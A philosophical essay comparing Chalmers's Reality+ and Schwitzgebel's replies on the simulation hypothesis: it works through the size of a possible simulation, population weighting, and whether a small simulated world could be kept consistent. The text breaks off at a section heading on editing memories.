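# Schwitzgebel's reply to Chalmers's Reality+ on simulation and radical skepticism

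## Chalmers's position in Reality+ (2022): a simulated world would be real

David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that we can't know we aren't living in a computer simulation. He also argues that this is much less alarming than it sounds, because a simulated world would be real, most of our ordinary beliefs about it would be true, and life in it could be roughly as good as life outside. In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel replies that the prospect is still alarming. He argues that a simulation might easily be small or brief, in which case much of what we believe is false, and that the evils of the world would make its makers look cruel or careless.

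René Descartes asked in his *Meditations* (1641) how he could know that he wasn't dreaming, or that an evil demon wasn't feeding him false experiences. If he couldn't rule these out, it was hard to see how he knew anything about the world outside his mind. Global skepticism is the view that we can know nothing, or almost nothing, about that external world. Local skepticism casts doubt only on some large class of beliefs, such as those about the past or about distant places.

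Chalmers replaces the demon with a computer. The simulation hypothesis, as he and Schwitzgebel discuss it, is the hypothesis that we are, and always have been, living in a computer simulation. A "sim" is a being that exists inside a simulation and is itself simulated, brain included. (Chalmers also applies the word to people like Neo in *The Matrix*, whose biological brain sits in a pod outside the simulation and gets its inputs from it. The statistical argument below mostly concerns the fully simulated kind, since they would probably be easier to make in bulk.)

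### The skeptical argument, with a computer in it

In Chalmers's *Précis of Reality+* the Cartesian argument for skepticism comes out like this:

1. You can't know that you're not in a simulation.
2. If you can't know that, then you know nothing about the external world.
3. So you know nothing about the external world.

The best-known replies reject the first premise. Descartes reasoned that a good God wouldn't let him be so badly wrong. G. E. Moore thought the evidence of perception was enough, and Bertrand Russell held that an ordinary external world explains our experiences better than a demon or a dream does. Chalmers thinks none of these replies succeeds. He accepts the first premise and rejects the second, which is a less common approach.

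Chalmers initially defends the first premise by arguing that any evidence against a simulation could itself be simulated. In *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an excerpt from the book published in Nautilus, he considers the forest around you, your cat, and the weight of your own body as possible evidence. A good enough simulation would send your brain the same signals as the real forest, and your brain would react in the same way. Evidence that we are in a simulation is easier to imagine. The simulators could lift the Sydney Harbour Bridge into the air and turn it upside down, or show us the source code. Chalmers thinks even that would fall short of proof, though it would probably convince him.

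This shows only that the hypothesis is possible, and a philosopher might answer that a bare possibility doesn't destroy knowledge. (You know where you parked the car, even though someone could have moved it.) Chalmers needs the possibility to be serious, so he turns to statistics.

### The simulation argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known version of this argument in 2003. Let *f* be the share of civilizations at our level that survive to reach a far more advanced stage, and let *N* be the average number of simulations of their own ancestors that each survivor runs. If each simulation holds about as many people as the original history did, the fraction of people with human-type experiences who are sims is

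*fN* / (*fN* + 1).

If only one civilization in a thousand survives, but the survivors run an average of a million simulations each, then *fN* is 1,000 and about 99.9 percent of such people are sims. The fraction of sims is low only if *fN* is low, which means that few civilizations survive or that the survivors run hardly any simulations.

Chalmers likes the reasoning but not the formula. In his *Online Appendices for Reality+*, he points out that the formula leaves out beings who have experiences like ours but are neither early humans nor sims, such as robots living in an unsimulated world. His own version therefore covers all "humanlike" beings, meaning roughly those with the same sorts of conscious experiences as we have. He calls anything that could stop humanlike sims from far outnumbering humanlike nonsims a "sim blocker". He concludes that either there are sim blockers or we are probably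 sims, because without sim blockers most humanlike beings are sims, and if most of them are sims, we probably are too.

Several things could block the creation of conscious sims. Intelligent or conscious sims might be impossible, or sims might take too much computing power. Nonsims might die out before making any, decide not to make them, or deliberately make only sims that aren't conscious. Chalmers claims that we can't know that any of these is true, but he doesn't claim that any is false.

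The step from "most humanlike beings are sims" to "we are probably sims" rests on a principle of indifference. If I know that a fraction *x* of the beings with exactly my experiences are sims, I should be confident to degree *x* that I'm one. Some philosophers object that their evidence includes more than their experiences, since a person who really sees a wooden desk has the desk as evidence and a sim doesn't. Chalmers replies that if you know nine out of ten apparent zebras in zoos are perfect holograms, you should be 90 percent confident that you're looking at a hologram even when you happen to be standing in front of a real zebra. What you know about holograms outweighs whatever evidence the real zebra adds. That seems right about zebras, and it's hard to see why the simulation case should be different.

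None of this establishes how likely the blockers are. In the book, Chalmers puts the probability that we are in a simulation at "at least 25 percent or so", though in the Nautilus interview *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers* he says that it's hard to put a probability on the hypothesis at all. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Simulation Scenarios* (2025), calls Chalmers's figure "a big number" and doesn't take the hypothesis seriously as a view of our actual situation. Schwitzgebel puts the probability between 0.1 and 1 percent.

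The skeptical argument doesn't require a probability as high as 25 percent. In his 2024 reply to critics, *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers invites a doubter to assign just 10 percent to the claim that conscious humanlike sims are possible and 10 percent to the claim that nonsims will make many of them. If the two are independent and nothing else prevents it, there is still a 1 percent chance that most humanlike beings are sims. He thinks 1 percent is plenty for taking the idea seriously. Whether it's also enough to undermine knowledge depends on how much certainty knowledge takes, and people who think it takes less will not be much troubled by the first premise.

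### Why the table would still be there

Chalmers responds to Descartes's problem with simulation realism, the view that the objects in a simulated world are real, so most ordinary beliefs held there are true. Without this view, his argument so far would make the problem worse. Many people find simulation realism baffling at first. In *The Matrix*, a child tells Neo that there is no spoon, and most viewers agree. Chalmers thinks the child should have said that the spoon exists and is digital.

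The argument starts from what physical words mean. Physicists have a theory in which photons carry light, interact with charged particles, and eventually lead to visual experiences in people. Nobody learned the word "photon" by inspecting a photon's inner nature. On Chalmers's account, photons are whatever plays the role described in the theory. If we're in a simulation, something digital in the computer plays that role, since otherwise the simulation wouldn't produce the patterns that physicists have measured. In that case, photons exist and are digital entities.

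The same goes for mass, charge, distance and the rest. Philosophers call this position structuralism: claims about the physical world are at bottom claims about structure, that is, about which things and properties stand in which causal and mathematical relations to one another and to our experiences. An article that preceded the book, Chalmers's *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, spells out the translation. Start with a theory that uses the word "charge", and write it as T(charge). Then replace the word with a variable, to get

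∃φ T(φ),

which reads "there is some property φ that does everything the theory says charge does". Chalmers holds that the two versions come to the same thing. An everyday claim such as "there is an object with a mass of two kilograms three meters from me" goes the same way:

∃x ∃φ ∃ψ (R₁(φ) & R₂(ψ) & φ(x) = 2 & ψ(x, me) = 3).

Here R₁ specifies the mass role and R₂ the distance role. The formula requires only that something play each role and that the numbers be correct, regardless of what plays the roles or what it is made of. A faithful simulation has a data structure for each object and a value for each property, and these values affect one another in the same pattern as the properties they represent. The formula is therefore also true in the simulation.

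The simulated world does differ from an unsimulated one, since it has a maker who might change its laws or shut it down, and a processor mediates between every cause and its effect. Chalmers tests whether such differences matter by imagining similar discoveries about an unsimulated world. Suppose physicists discovered that mass depends on something deeper, or that a god personally carries out every causal interaction. People would be astonished, but they wouldn't conclude that nothing has mass. They would have to give up a few theoretical beliefs, such as the belief that mass is fundamental, but would keep their everyday ones.

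Another worry is that a simulated Empire State Building doesn't weigh 331 million kilograms, since it may run on a few grams of circuitry. Chalmers agrees, if we are the ones running the simulation. Our word "mass" refers to whatever plays the mass role in our own world, so if our world is unsimulated, the building in the computer has only a digital counterpart of mass. But if we have always been in a simulation, our word "mass" has always referred to a digital property, and the building on Fifth Avenue has 331 million kilograms of it.

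For the ordinary belief that there is a table here to be true, something in front of you must hold up your coffee, resist your hand, stay put when you leave the room, and cause the sights and touches that tables cause. A collection of atoms does all this in an unsimulated world, and a pattern of bits does it in a simulation, by way of simulated atoms. The belief is true in both cases because it is not about what atoms ultimately are. So you can be unsure whether you're in a simulation and still know that there is a table here, much as people knew about tables for thousands of years without knowing any quantum mechanics. Chalmers therefore rejects the second premise.

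In his 2022 review of *Reality+*, Yuval Avnur suspects that Chalmers's answer to the skeptic is just a clever way of talking. A skeptic could invent the word "tabby" for anything that plays the causal role of a table. The skeptic could then say "I know there's a tabby here, but I don't know whether there's a table", and would know exactly as much about the world as Chalmers does. Neither knows whether their table experiences are caused by a simulator, a demon's idea or a dream. Chalmers has replaced ignorance about whether it's a table with ignorance about what the table is, and Avnur can't see that anyone has gained by the change.

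He is right that simulation realism doesn't reduce this ignorance. But if Chalmers is right about what "table" already means, the choice of words isn't arbitrary. "Tabby" is then just a second word for tables, and a skeptic who claims to know about tabbies has given up the claim that we know nothing about the external world. We would still be ignorant about the deep nature of things, but physics leaves us with some of that ignorance anyway. Chalmers's reply to the skeptic therefore depends heavily on whether structuralism gets the meanings of ordinary words right.

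The philosopher Terry Horgan thinks a sim's beliefs about space would be false. On his view, we are directly acquainted with spatial properties in experience, and when we judge that one thing is to the left of another, we attribute *those* properties to them, not just whatever plays the space role. Nothing in a computer is laid out that way. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers replies by distinguishing "Edenic" space, the absolute, Euclidean container that experience seems to present, from ordinary space, which is whatever plays the space role. A simulation has no Edenic space, but relativity gives us good reason to think that our world has none either, and ordinary spatial claims, such as that Michael Jordan is over six feet tall, are still true.

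### How far the argument reaches

All of this depends on the simulation having the same structure as the world we believe in. In his 2024 reply, Chalmers says explicitly that most of our beliefs are true if we are in a *perfect* simulation, one that simulates a whole universe very accurately. If the program leaves something out, nothing plays that thing's role, so nothing makes beliefs about it true. Chalmers had already considered a simulation that models only the solar system in detail. Its inhabitants would be right about the computers on their desks but wrong about many of the stars.

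Chalmers's position doesn't rule out skepticism about other minds. He is a structuralist about the physical world but not about consciousness, so someone in a simulation could have true beliefs about tables and other physical objects and still be wrong that their colleagues are conscious.

Chalmers addresses these cases in the last chapter of *Reality+*, where he discusses simulations that cover only a small region or a short time. He argues against these partly on grounds of simplicity. He also considers stranger possibilities such as Boltzmann brains, short-lived brains that some physical theories predict will form by chance in an infinite universe. He concludes that these possibilities raise important skeptical challenges but that "none lead to global skepticism". This is a modest result, and he warns in the book's introduction that his analysis doesn't prove that we know a great deal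 about the external world.

A person can escape global skepticism and still be wrong about most of what they care about. Your desk could be real, for example, while your childhood, home town and absent friends are not. Starting from this problem, Schwitzgebel grants simulation realism for the sake of argument and asks how confident we should be that a simulation containing us would also contain the past, places and people we believe in.

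## Schwitzgebel's case, 2011 to 2024: the simulation might be small or brief

Schwitzgebel first raised this problem in August 2011, more than ten years before *Reality+*, in response to Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had asked whether "we" are living in a simulation, and Schwitzgebel wondered who "we" referred to. Bostrom seemed to assume that simulators would create whole societies and keep them going. But AI researchers at the time mostly simulated a single being for a short while, and computer game characters lasted only hours. If those cases are typical, someone who thinks they're probably a sim should also take seriously the possibility that they could be switched off at any moment, or that their memories were pre-installed.

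Bostrom replied by email within days. He pointed out that a simulation of human history contains billions of people, so a few of these would contain as many conscious people as billions of "me-simulations", which have only one each. He also asked whether anyone could build convincing replicas of people without simulating them in so much detail that they became conscious. If nobody could, the people you meet are evidence that you're not the only conscious person. Schwitzgebel thought the answer depended on how long the simulation lasts. He had been alone in his office for half an hour, and unconscious programs could probably have faked his internet contact in that time. He argued that unless Bostrom could show that most sims live in long, populous simulations, the simulation hypothesis had more skeptical consequences than Bostrom was suggesting.

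Bostrom broadly agreed. Until we know more, he wrote, the simulation hypothesis should make us somewhat more confident in outlying possibilities, such as versions of solipsism and impending extinction. To get further, we would have to think about why advanced civilizations would make simulations. He thought we should have little confidence in our ability to work that out, but not despair completely.

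In April 2022, three months after *Reality+* came out, Schwitzgebel brought the worry to a wider audience in a Los Angeles Times essay, which he reposted as *Let's Hope We Don't Live in a Simulation* (2022). He notes that most of the simulations we run are games or scientific studies, and that we soon shut them down. They also leave a lot out. The cities in SimCity don't sit on a fully detailed continent, and the soldiers in a war game are fighting for causes that don't exist. Schwitzgebel argues that remembering history and having been to Wisconsin don't show that our own world is large or old. If someone made the citizens of SimCity conscious, they'd probably be just as sure of their memories, since a simulation is richer if its inhabitants believe they live on a huge planet with a long past.

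The essay then argues that we have no good grounds for confidence that a simulation containing us would be large and stable. If our own simulations are a good guide to simulations in general, long-lived sims are rare, and if they're a bad guide, we know even less about what simulated lives are like.

The first option is weak evidence. Nobody in SimCity is conscious, so we can learn little from it about how people would treat simulations with conscious inhabitants. The first option also relies on counting simulations, when Bostrom's point was that we should count people. The second option is stronger because it assumes only that we don't know what simulators typically do, which is true.

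### The Size Question

In his 2024 commentary, Schwitzgebel states the worry more exactly, starting with two extremes. One simulation contains the entire observable universe in microscopic detail and runs for many billions of years. The other contains only you and what you can immediately perceive, and it started five minutes ago and will end in five more. Somewhere between the two, simulations become small enough to be "epistemically catastrophic", which means that a substantial share of our everyday beliefs are false, or aren't about anything, because the things we take for granted don't exist.

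A simulation can be small in space, if only one city exists; in time, if it began ten years ago and you never had the childhood you remember; or in population, if most of the people you seem to meet are mock-ups with no conscious experience. It can be small in one of these ways but not the others. For example, a simulation with a full-sized Earth and eight billion conscious people could still be only ten years old.

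The Size Question is how confident we should be that, if we're in a simulation, it is large enough to contain more or less everything we care about, including billions of people, a reasonably deep past and a reasonably long future. Optimists think we should be confident of this, and pessimists, including Schwitzgebel, deny it. He thinks that if we are in a simulation, we should give substantial credence to its being catastrophically small, and he suggests "10%? 50%? 90%?" without choosing among them. This makes pessimism quite easy to defend, since someone who is 90 percent sure that the simulation would be large already counts as a pessimist.

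Schwitzgebel considers three approaches to the question. The first is to plead radical ignorance, on the grounds that we have essentially no idea why anyone would create a simulated Earth, how many there are, what they cost, what might go wrong with them or how long they usually last. He finds this attitude reasonable, but it can't help the optimist, because someone with no idea how large simulations tend to be can't be confident that theirs is large.

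The second approach treats some beliefs as fixed and needing no support from evidence. G. E. Moore's "here is a hand" is the standard example, and followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein call such beliefs "hinges" because the rest of our reasoning depends on them. If "billions of people exist" is a hinge, the optimist seems to win without an argument. Schwitzgebel replies that hinges can change. "No one has ever walked on the Moon" was once a hinge, and Annalisa Coliva, a recent defender of the approach, accepts that people can revise hinges under the right conditions. Discovering that you're a sim would surely meet those conditions.

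I think he's right about that, because the Size Question is conditional. Normally we're entitled to trust our memories without checking them first. But here we're supposing that somebody built our world, and perhaps our memories with it, and asking what we should then believe. If we still treat our memories as beyond question, we're assuming the answer.

Schwitzgebel and Chalmers both favor the third approach, which is to look at the evidence. Chalmers has two main arguments that a simulation containing us would be large. The first is that a large simulation is simpler than a small one that has to fake everything beyond its edges, but Schwitzgebel doubts that simplicity can settle the matter. The second, which Bostrom made in 2011, is that large simulations contain many more people.

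### Weighting by population

Schwitzgebel's own example shows how powerful this argument can be. Suppose a civilization makes a million simulations of one person alone in a room, and only one simulation of a planet with a billion people. If you gave each simulation an equal chance of being yours, you'd be almost certain you were alone. But a billion of the 1.001 billion simulated people live on the planet. If you're equally likely to be any of these people, you're a thousand times more likely to be on the planet than alone in a room.

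Schwitzgebel accepts that this is a good reason not to divide one's credence evenly among simulations, but he replies that the resources a simulation requires may matter more. We rarely simulate worlds with billions of individually modeled inhabitants, and when we do simulate the whole planet, as in climate models, we treat people only as aggregates. We run lots of small simulations because they require few resources. Our simulators might have unlimited resources, or laws against making catastrophically small worlds, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be highly confident of either.

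In his December 2024 reply, Chalmers says the argument already accounts for the resources needed to run simulations. Tiny simulations, which contain one or a few people for a short time with few memories active, need fewer resources, so he supposes there are a million of them for every large one. Even at that ratio, he says, they should get only a thousandth of our credence. He doesn't know the true ratio, but as long as it's "under a billion or so", he thinks most of our credence should go to large simulations.

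If there are *r* tiny simulations of one person for every large simulation of a billion people, the share of people who live in tiny ones is

*r* / (*r* + 1,000,000,000).

| Tiny simulations per large one | Share of people in tiny simulations |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 percent |
| 111 million | 10 percent |
| 1 billion | 50 percent |
| 1 trillion | 99.9 percent |

At Chalmers's threshold of a billion, the two kinds of simulation hold equal numbers of people. Schwitzgebel doesn't need a ratio that high, because he counts 10 percent as substantial, and tiny simulations hold 10 percent of the people when they outnumber large ones by about 111 million to one.

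Chalmers is right that it would be a mistake to count resource demands twice, but they are also a reason to think that the ratio of small simulations to large ones might be far more than a million. If the resources a simulation needs rise in proportion to the number of people in it, one large simulation uses as much as a billion tiny ones of the same length. Simulators who devoted equal resources to the two kinds would land exactly on Chalmers's threshold. Judging by the climate models, Chalmers may face a worse problem, because simulators interested in whole planets may have no use for simulating each person. In that case, there might be no large simulations with conscious people in them for population weighting to favor.

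Chalmers also appeals to the simulators' motives. He finds tiny simulations of creatures with few memories "somewhat odd", and it's unclear to him why anyone would make them, whereas large simulations have obvious uses in science and prediction. For instance, if whole universes became easy to simulate, scientists could try out different laws of nature to learn what kinds of universe are possible.

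This is a reason to expect some large simulations, but I don't find it a convincing reason to expect few tiny ones. Schwitzgebel's 2022 essay had already named two motives for small simulations, entertainment and research, and both seem likely to produce many of them. A psychologist who wanted to know how people react to bad news might run the same ten minutes over and over with small changes, and wouldn't need to simulate a whole planet. Bostrom's uncertainty about the motives of simulators still seems appropriate.

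The weighting argument also has less force against medium-sized simulations, such as a single city. If a simulated Earth has eight billion people and a simulated city has eight million, a thousand simulated cities have as many people as one simulated Earth. Chalmers sets such cases aside for a different reason, which is that he doubts anyone could fake the world outside the city well enough.

### Two tests of the argument

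Neither author tries the following two tests. The first uses the version of Chalmers's principle of indifference that he gives in the *Online Appendices for Reality+* for cases where nobody knows the fraction of sims. Under this principle, my confidence that I'm a sim should equal the *expected* fraction, which is found by multiplying the fraction under each possibility by the probability of that possibility and adding up the results.

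We can apply the same rule to tiny simulations. Suppose you're 90 percent confident that there are a million of them for every large one, and 10 percent confident that there are a trillion. The expected share of people in tiny simulations is then

(0.9 × 0.001) + (0.1 × 0.999) ≈ 0.1,

or about 10 percent. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility that you thought unlikely. So it isn't enough for Chalmers that the ratio is *probably* under a billion. To keep the credence in tiny simulations down to a thousandth, he would have to be about 99.9 percent sure that the ratio isn't far above a billion, and it's hard to see how anyone could be that sure about the habits of unknown simulators.

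The rule is open to dispute. Lewis and Fallis (2023), in *Simulation and self-location*, argue that Bostrom and Chalmers reason in an unorthodox way about which person they might be. They compare the simulation argument with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads they wake her once, and if it lands tails they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. The orthodox view is that when she wakes, her confidence that the coin landed heads should be one third, because there are more wakings if it landed tails. Similarly, the orthodox approach gives extra weight to possibilities that contain more people in your situation. Lewis and Fallis conclude that if you accept Bostrom's and Chalmers's other premises and reason in the orthodox way, you're almost certainly in a simulation.

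Schwitzgebel cites their paper only as a source of concerns about weighting by population. On the Size Question, the orthodox approach could push in either direction, so changing the rule doesn't clearly help the optimist. The approach gives more weight to possibilities that contain more people. A trillion-to-one ratio therefore gains weight if it comes about because simulators make more tiny simulations, and loses weight if it comes about because they make fewer large ones.

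The second test is a simulation of the whole Earth, with eight billion conscious people, that lasts for ten minutes. Weighting simulations by population doesn't discount this one, because its population is large. If the resources needed are proportional to running time, simulators could run about five million of these with the resources needed to run the same eight billion people for a century. If they devoted equal resources to the two kinds, nearly everyone would live in a brief simulation. Even if we counted minutes of experience instead of people, which gives long simulations more weight, half of those minutes would be in brief ones.

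Chalmers would answer that such a simulation needs eight billion sets of consistent memories, and that the obvious way to produce them is to simulate the past. That's a serious difficulty, but it's a separate argument and applies only to simulations that began recently. A simulation with a complete and genuine past could still end tomorrow. In his Size Question, Schwitzgebel asks for a reasonably long future as well as a past, and he opens the commentary with the worry that sims can't count on a tomorrow. Chalmers says a large simulation must include most of the Earth, its people, and the people and places we care about, but he doesn't mention the future. The number of people in a simulation gives us no reason to think its makers will keep it running.

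### The concession, and what the numbers come to

Chalmers is "somewhat inclined" towards a fairly high credence that if we're in a simulation, it's a large one, but he calls this quite tentative. He would therefore allow a probability of at least one in ten that it would be small, which he notes Schwitzgebel counts as substantial. One in ten is a hundred times the one in a thousand that Chalmers reached by weighting, and the first test shows how a little doubt about the ratio could account for the difference.

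Chalmers is thus a pessimist about the Size Question by Schwitzgebel's standard, but only barely. He describes Schwitzgebel's claims as "compatible with the general line in *Reality+*", since the book's main target was global skepticism. He adds that he hasn't refuted the local skepticism that small simulations would bring. But he hesitates to agree that we should hope we aren't in a simulation.

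These credences are all conditional on our being in a simulation. To get an overall credence that we live in a small simulation, we multiply them by the credence that we live in a simulation at all. Chalmers's figures are 25 percent and 10 percent, both minimums, so his overall credence is at least 2.5 percent. Schwitzgebel puts the simulation hypothesis at 0.1 to 1 percent and the conditional credence at 10 to 90 percent, so his overall credence is between 0.01 and 0.9 percent. Although Chalmers is the more reassuring of the two, his minimum is about 3 to 250 times higher than Schwitzgebel's credence.

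Neither author makes this calculation, but Schwitzgebel directly estimates something close to it in *The Weirdness of the World* (2024), where he puts his credence that he is a short-term sim at about one in a thousand. That is within the range above and is one twenty-fifth of the figure for Chalmers.

Most of the gap between Chalmers and Schwitzgebel comes from their different estimates of how likely it is that we're in a simulation. If Chalmers adopted Schwitzgebel's estimate but kept his own one in ten, his overall credence would be between 0.01 and 0.1 percent, at the low end of Schwitzgebel's range.

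## December 2024: could a small simulation be kept consistent?

Counting people does little to rule out a simulated city, or a simulated Earth that began last week, since these could contain millions or billions of people. Chalmers instead argues that the inhabitants would have memories, photographs and news of things that don't exist, and he doubts that simulators could make all of this consistent without simulating the missing things too.

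Both cases come from the last chapter of *Reality+*. In Schwitzgebel's version of the first, one city has existed for at least a hundred years, and nothing exists beyond it. Its people have real conversations, in real rooms and on real roads. Anyone who looks past the edge sees a false screen, and anyone who travels past it stops existing until the day they return, when they have false memories of having been elsewhere. All news from afar is fake, and so is the childhood of anyone who remembers growing up in another town. In the second case, the whole world began on 1 April 2024, with fossils, old buildings, historical documents and memories already in place. The adults were never children, and most of the dead people they remember never lived.

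### Simple laws and expensive worlds

In the book, Chalmers objects that neither a simulated city nor a recently started simulation is simple. Whoever runs the city has to coordinate everyone's false memories, produce views of fields and roads beyond the edge, and make up the news, all without contradicting themselves. A global simulation needs only "a few simple laws of nature", which the simulators can set going and leave alone. Chalmers says "the obvious way" to get the right fossils in a recently started world is to run a detailed simulation of the past, in which case the world isn't new.

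Schwitzgebel answers that simple laws are only one kind of simplicity. A planet contains far more objects, people and complicated events than a city does, so simulating it takes more computing power. Chalmers accepts this, and suggests that simulators who care mainly about human lives might stop at the edge of the Solar System and fake the light from everything beyond it. But simulators who do that are no longer just setting a few laws going and leaving them alone. Schwitzgebel asks why simulators who would fake the galaxies to save resources wouldn't also fake everything outside one city, if one city is all they want.

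Schwitzgebel has the better argument here. Simplicity is a good guide for choosing between theories of a world that nobody designed. If somebody did design it, we need to know what they wanted and how hard it was to achieve. A program that applies a few laws to every particle on Earth may be short, but it needs an enormous amount of computing, which the simulators have to provide. They might well prefer a longer, messier program that does less computing.

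### Where the memories would come from

In his reply of 16 December 2024, Chalmers makes a stronger argument, based on memories and records. You have detailed memories of the people and places you care about, along with photographs and messages. In a small simulation, many of those people and places don't exist, but something must have produced your memories of them. The obvious source is a simulation of them. Those people have detailed memories of others, however, so the simulators need to simulate the others too, and before long they have simulated most of the Earth.

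Chalmers considers whether simulators could use less demanding sources, such as stock images, actors or deepfakes, but he doubts that these could produce vivid memories of family and close friends. Simulators might instead simulate your family in full, your family's friends roughly, and everyone further away as images and statistics. He finds it unclear how the fully simulated people would interact with the roughly simulated ones.

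Simulators could also avoid the problem by simulating someone who is using few memories. A person who has just woken up may have only a vague sense of having a life and a world outside, and the simulation could end as soon as she tries to recall more. Chalmers grants that we perhaps can't always rule this out, but the approach wouldn't work for even a single day of remembering, reading and talking to people. So he thinks simulators who start small will be pushed towards either a tiny simulation or a large one. An isolated population in an earlier century might have been a natural stopping point between the two, but modern travel and communications have made stopping there much harder.

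Chalmers imagines coming home to New York after a trip to San Francisco. If only New York exists, the simulators must give him detailed memories of the trip, and he thinks they would need a detailed model of San Francisco and of his route through it. The same is true of almost anywhere on Earth that a New Yorker might visit. He also imagines remembering a long Zoom conversation with Schwitzgebel, who was apparently in California. Chalmers's half really happened, but something had to produce the other half, and he thinks only a more or less complete simulation of Schwitzgebel would do, because a crude imitation would be easy to detect. New Yorkers remember rich conversations with many outsiders, who in turn talk about other people and sometimes have them on screen.

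The weak point is the assumption that a detailed memory requires a detailed model of the thing remembered. Someone who spends a week in San Francisco comes home with perhaps a few dozen scenes, and doesn't remember what was in most of the shop windows. A novelist can write scenes like these without working out the rest of the city. Keeping everything consistent is harder, because the photographs have to match the scenes and the friend who came along has to remember the same dinner. Suppose each of a city's eight million people shares memories with 500 others in the city. That makes two billion relationships to keep consistent, which is a huge amount of checking, but it isn't the same as simulating everything those people remember. The results don't have to be perfect either, since friends in an unsimulated world often disagree about what happened at dinner and blame it on bad memory.

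### Starting a world with its past already in place

Schwitzgebel replied on his blog on 18 December, two days after Chalmers's paper came out. He separates two problems. The Seeding Challenge is to give a newly started world consistent memories and records without simulating its past. The Boundaries Challenge is to give a city-sized world consistent travel memories, calls and news without simulating what lies outside.

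On seeding, he points out that computer games already generate terrain automatically. Simulators could fix the large features of their world first, then fill in smaller ones to fit, and check the result for contradictions before launch. For a war, they might settle when it ended, then which towns it destroyed, then whose grandfather died in it. Nobody is alive in the world yet, so nobody can notice a mistake, and the simulators can take as long as they need to correct it.

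He then compares the resources needed for seeding with those needed to run thousands of years of history. Simulators who want ten years of the present, and who first run five thousand years of history, simulate 500 years of preparation for every year they want. The difference in resources is less extreme than that because the population would be smaller for most of the history. Still, seeding would have to be very difficult before running the history took fewer resources.

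Terrain, however, is easier to keep consistent than people, whose personalities, native languages and decades of memories must all fit together. Chalmers could say that a process good enough to work out what billions of people would remember must first work out what they would have done, and that this comes close to simulating their lives. If it came close enough, their past would have happened after all, while the simulation was being prepared. But simulators could instead choose a memory and work backwards, adjusting other things to fit without simulating all the days in between. We don't know whether that would work well enough. Schwitzgebel's position allows for this uncertainty, since he claims only that small simulations deserve a substantial share of our credence.

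The share of the simulators' resources that a simulation would use is also uncertain, because it depends on their computers. In *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers discusses an objection from the physicist Max Tegmark, who says that we can't infer anything about the computing resources of a universe simulating ours from the resources of our own. Chalmers answers that if our world can support simulations, any world that contains ours can too. That sets a minimum for what the simulators can do, but no maximum. Simulating five thousand years of history might put a ruinous strain on their resources, or it might use a negligible share. If the share were negligible, Schwitzgebel's comparison would lose most of its force.

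In the appendices, Chalmers also criticizes an assumption behind Bostrom's formula, that each simulation includes everyone who lived before civilization reached an advanced stage. He thinks many or most simulations will probably be "more local", although he says this changes the numbers by only a couple of orders of magnitude, or a factor of about a hundred. Roughly a hundred billion people have ever lived, and a hundredth of them is still a billion people, so he isn't conceding that most simulations are cities. But the range he allows easily includes a simulation with no past that contains the eight billion people alive today.

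### Faking the world outside

In a book excerpt published in Nautilus, Chalmers illustrates the Boundaries Challenge with the film *The Thirteenth Floor* (1999), in which the simulators built only Southern California. When the main character tries to drive to Nevada, he passes signs saying the road is closed, then sees the mountains turn into thin green lines. Chalmers concludes that simulators would have to add detail as they went. For example, a rough model of the far side of the Moon would do until a spacecraft could photograph it.

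Schwitzgebel's answer is also to add things when someone needs them. The simulators could create a conversation partner for the length of a call and then remove him. If they needed more time to get him right, they could pause the whole city, and nobody inside would notice because their thoughts would pause too.

This is a good answer to the Zoom example. Chalmers may be right that only a full simulation of Schwitzgebel could keep up his side of a long conversation, but the simulators need to run it only during the conversation, and can keep a record for next time. Suppose eight million New Yorkers each spend an hour a day talking to one outsider, with the calls spread evenly over the day. The simulators then need about 333,000 outsiders at any moment, or around 4 percent of the city's population. Even if other people wandering into view raised that number tenfold, it would be less than half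 the city's population. These conversations would lead towards a simulation of billions of people, as Chalmers expects, only if the outsiders had to be simulated between calls too.

Both authors mention language models as possible stand-ins for distant people. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on the works of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions, collecting four answers from the model for each of his. Experts on Dennett picked out his answer 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance, and ordinary participants did little better than chance at telling the model from a human philosopher. Chalmers objects that the test used only short texts in special contexts. Newer models have since done well in live conversation. In a study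 by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), judges held five-minute text chats with a person and an AI system, then chose which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges chose it 73 percent of the time. Passing for a stranger in a short text chat is much easier than passing for an old friend on video. Chalmers adds, correctly, that a perfect stand-in would itself be a high-grade simulation of a person, though it wouldn't be a simulation of California.

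The stand-ins may not be conscious, in which case people in the city are wrong about the minds of everyone they know elsewhere. Chalmers replies that this casts more doubt on our knowledge of other minds than on our knowledge of the physical world. His reply helps him against global skepticism but not on the Size Question, because Schwitzgebel counts a world as small if most of the people in it are mock-ups.

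If the stand-ins are conscious, the simulators in the example above create eight million short-lived people a day, because every hour-long call gets a new partner. Within a year these people outnumber the permanent residents by more than 300 to one. Each of them exists for an hour but remembers a whole life. Population weighting then has a strange consequence, since anyone who used it while on a video call would have to wonder whether they were a permanent resident or a stand-in.

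News, webcams and scientific instruments cause a different kind of trouble, because they produce records that people can study later. Chalmers discusses this in an appendix on "shortcut simulations", which use simplified models to reduce computation. If a bowl of ice melts with nobody watching, the simulators may need to know only the temperature of the water a day later. If someone watches, the simulators need a more detailed model of the melting, and if someone films it for scientific analysis, they need a far more detailed one. Chalmers thinks simplifying a hurricane would be risky, because hurricanes leave traces on everything around them, and a simplified one would leave subtly different traces that somebody could in principle analyze.

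People in a simulated New York know a hurricane in Florida only through pictures and measurements, so the simulators need only as much detail as someone in New York will actually check, rather than everything they could check in principle. Chalmers allows that simulators who control which observations people make, and when, have much more freedom to use simple models. Simulators who plan to stop after a week also have more freedom, because people have little time to analyze what they observe.

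The computer scientist Julian Togelius suggested to Chalmers that we may already have evidence of such shortcuts. In some versions of quantum mechanics, reality becomes determinate only when someone is conscious of it, which is what we'd expect if simulators filled in details only as people observed them. Chalmers replies that the indeterminate state may be no easier to simulate than the determinate one.

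### Editing memories

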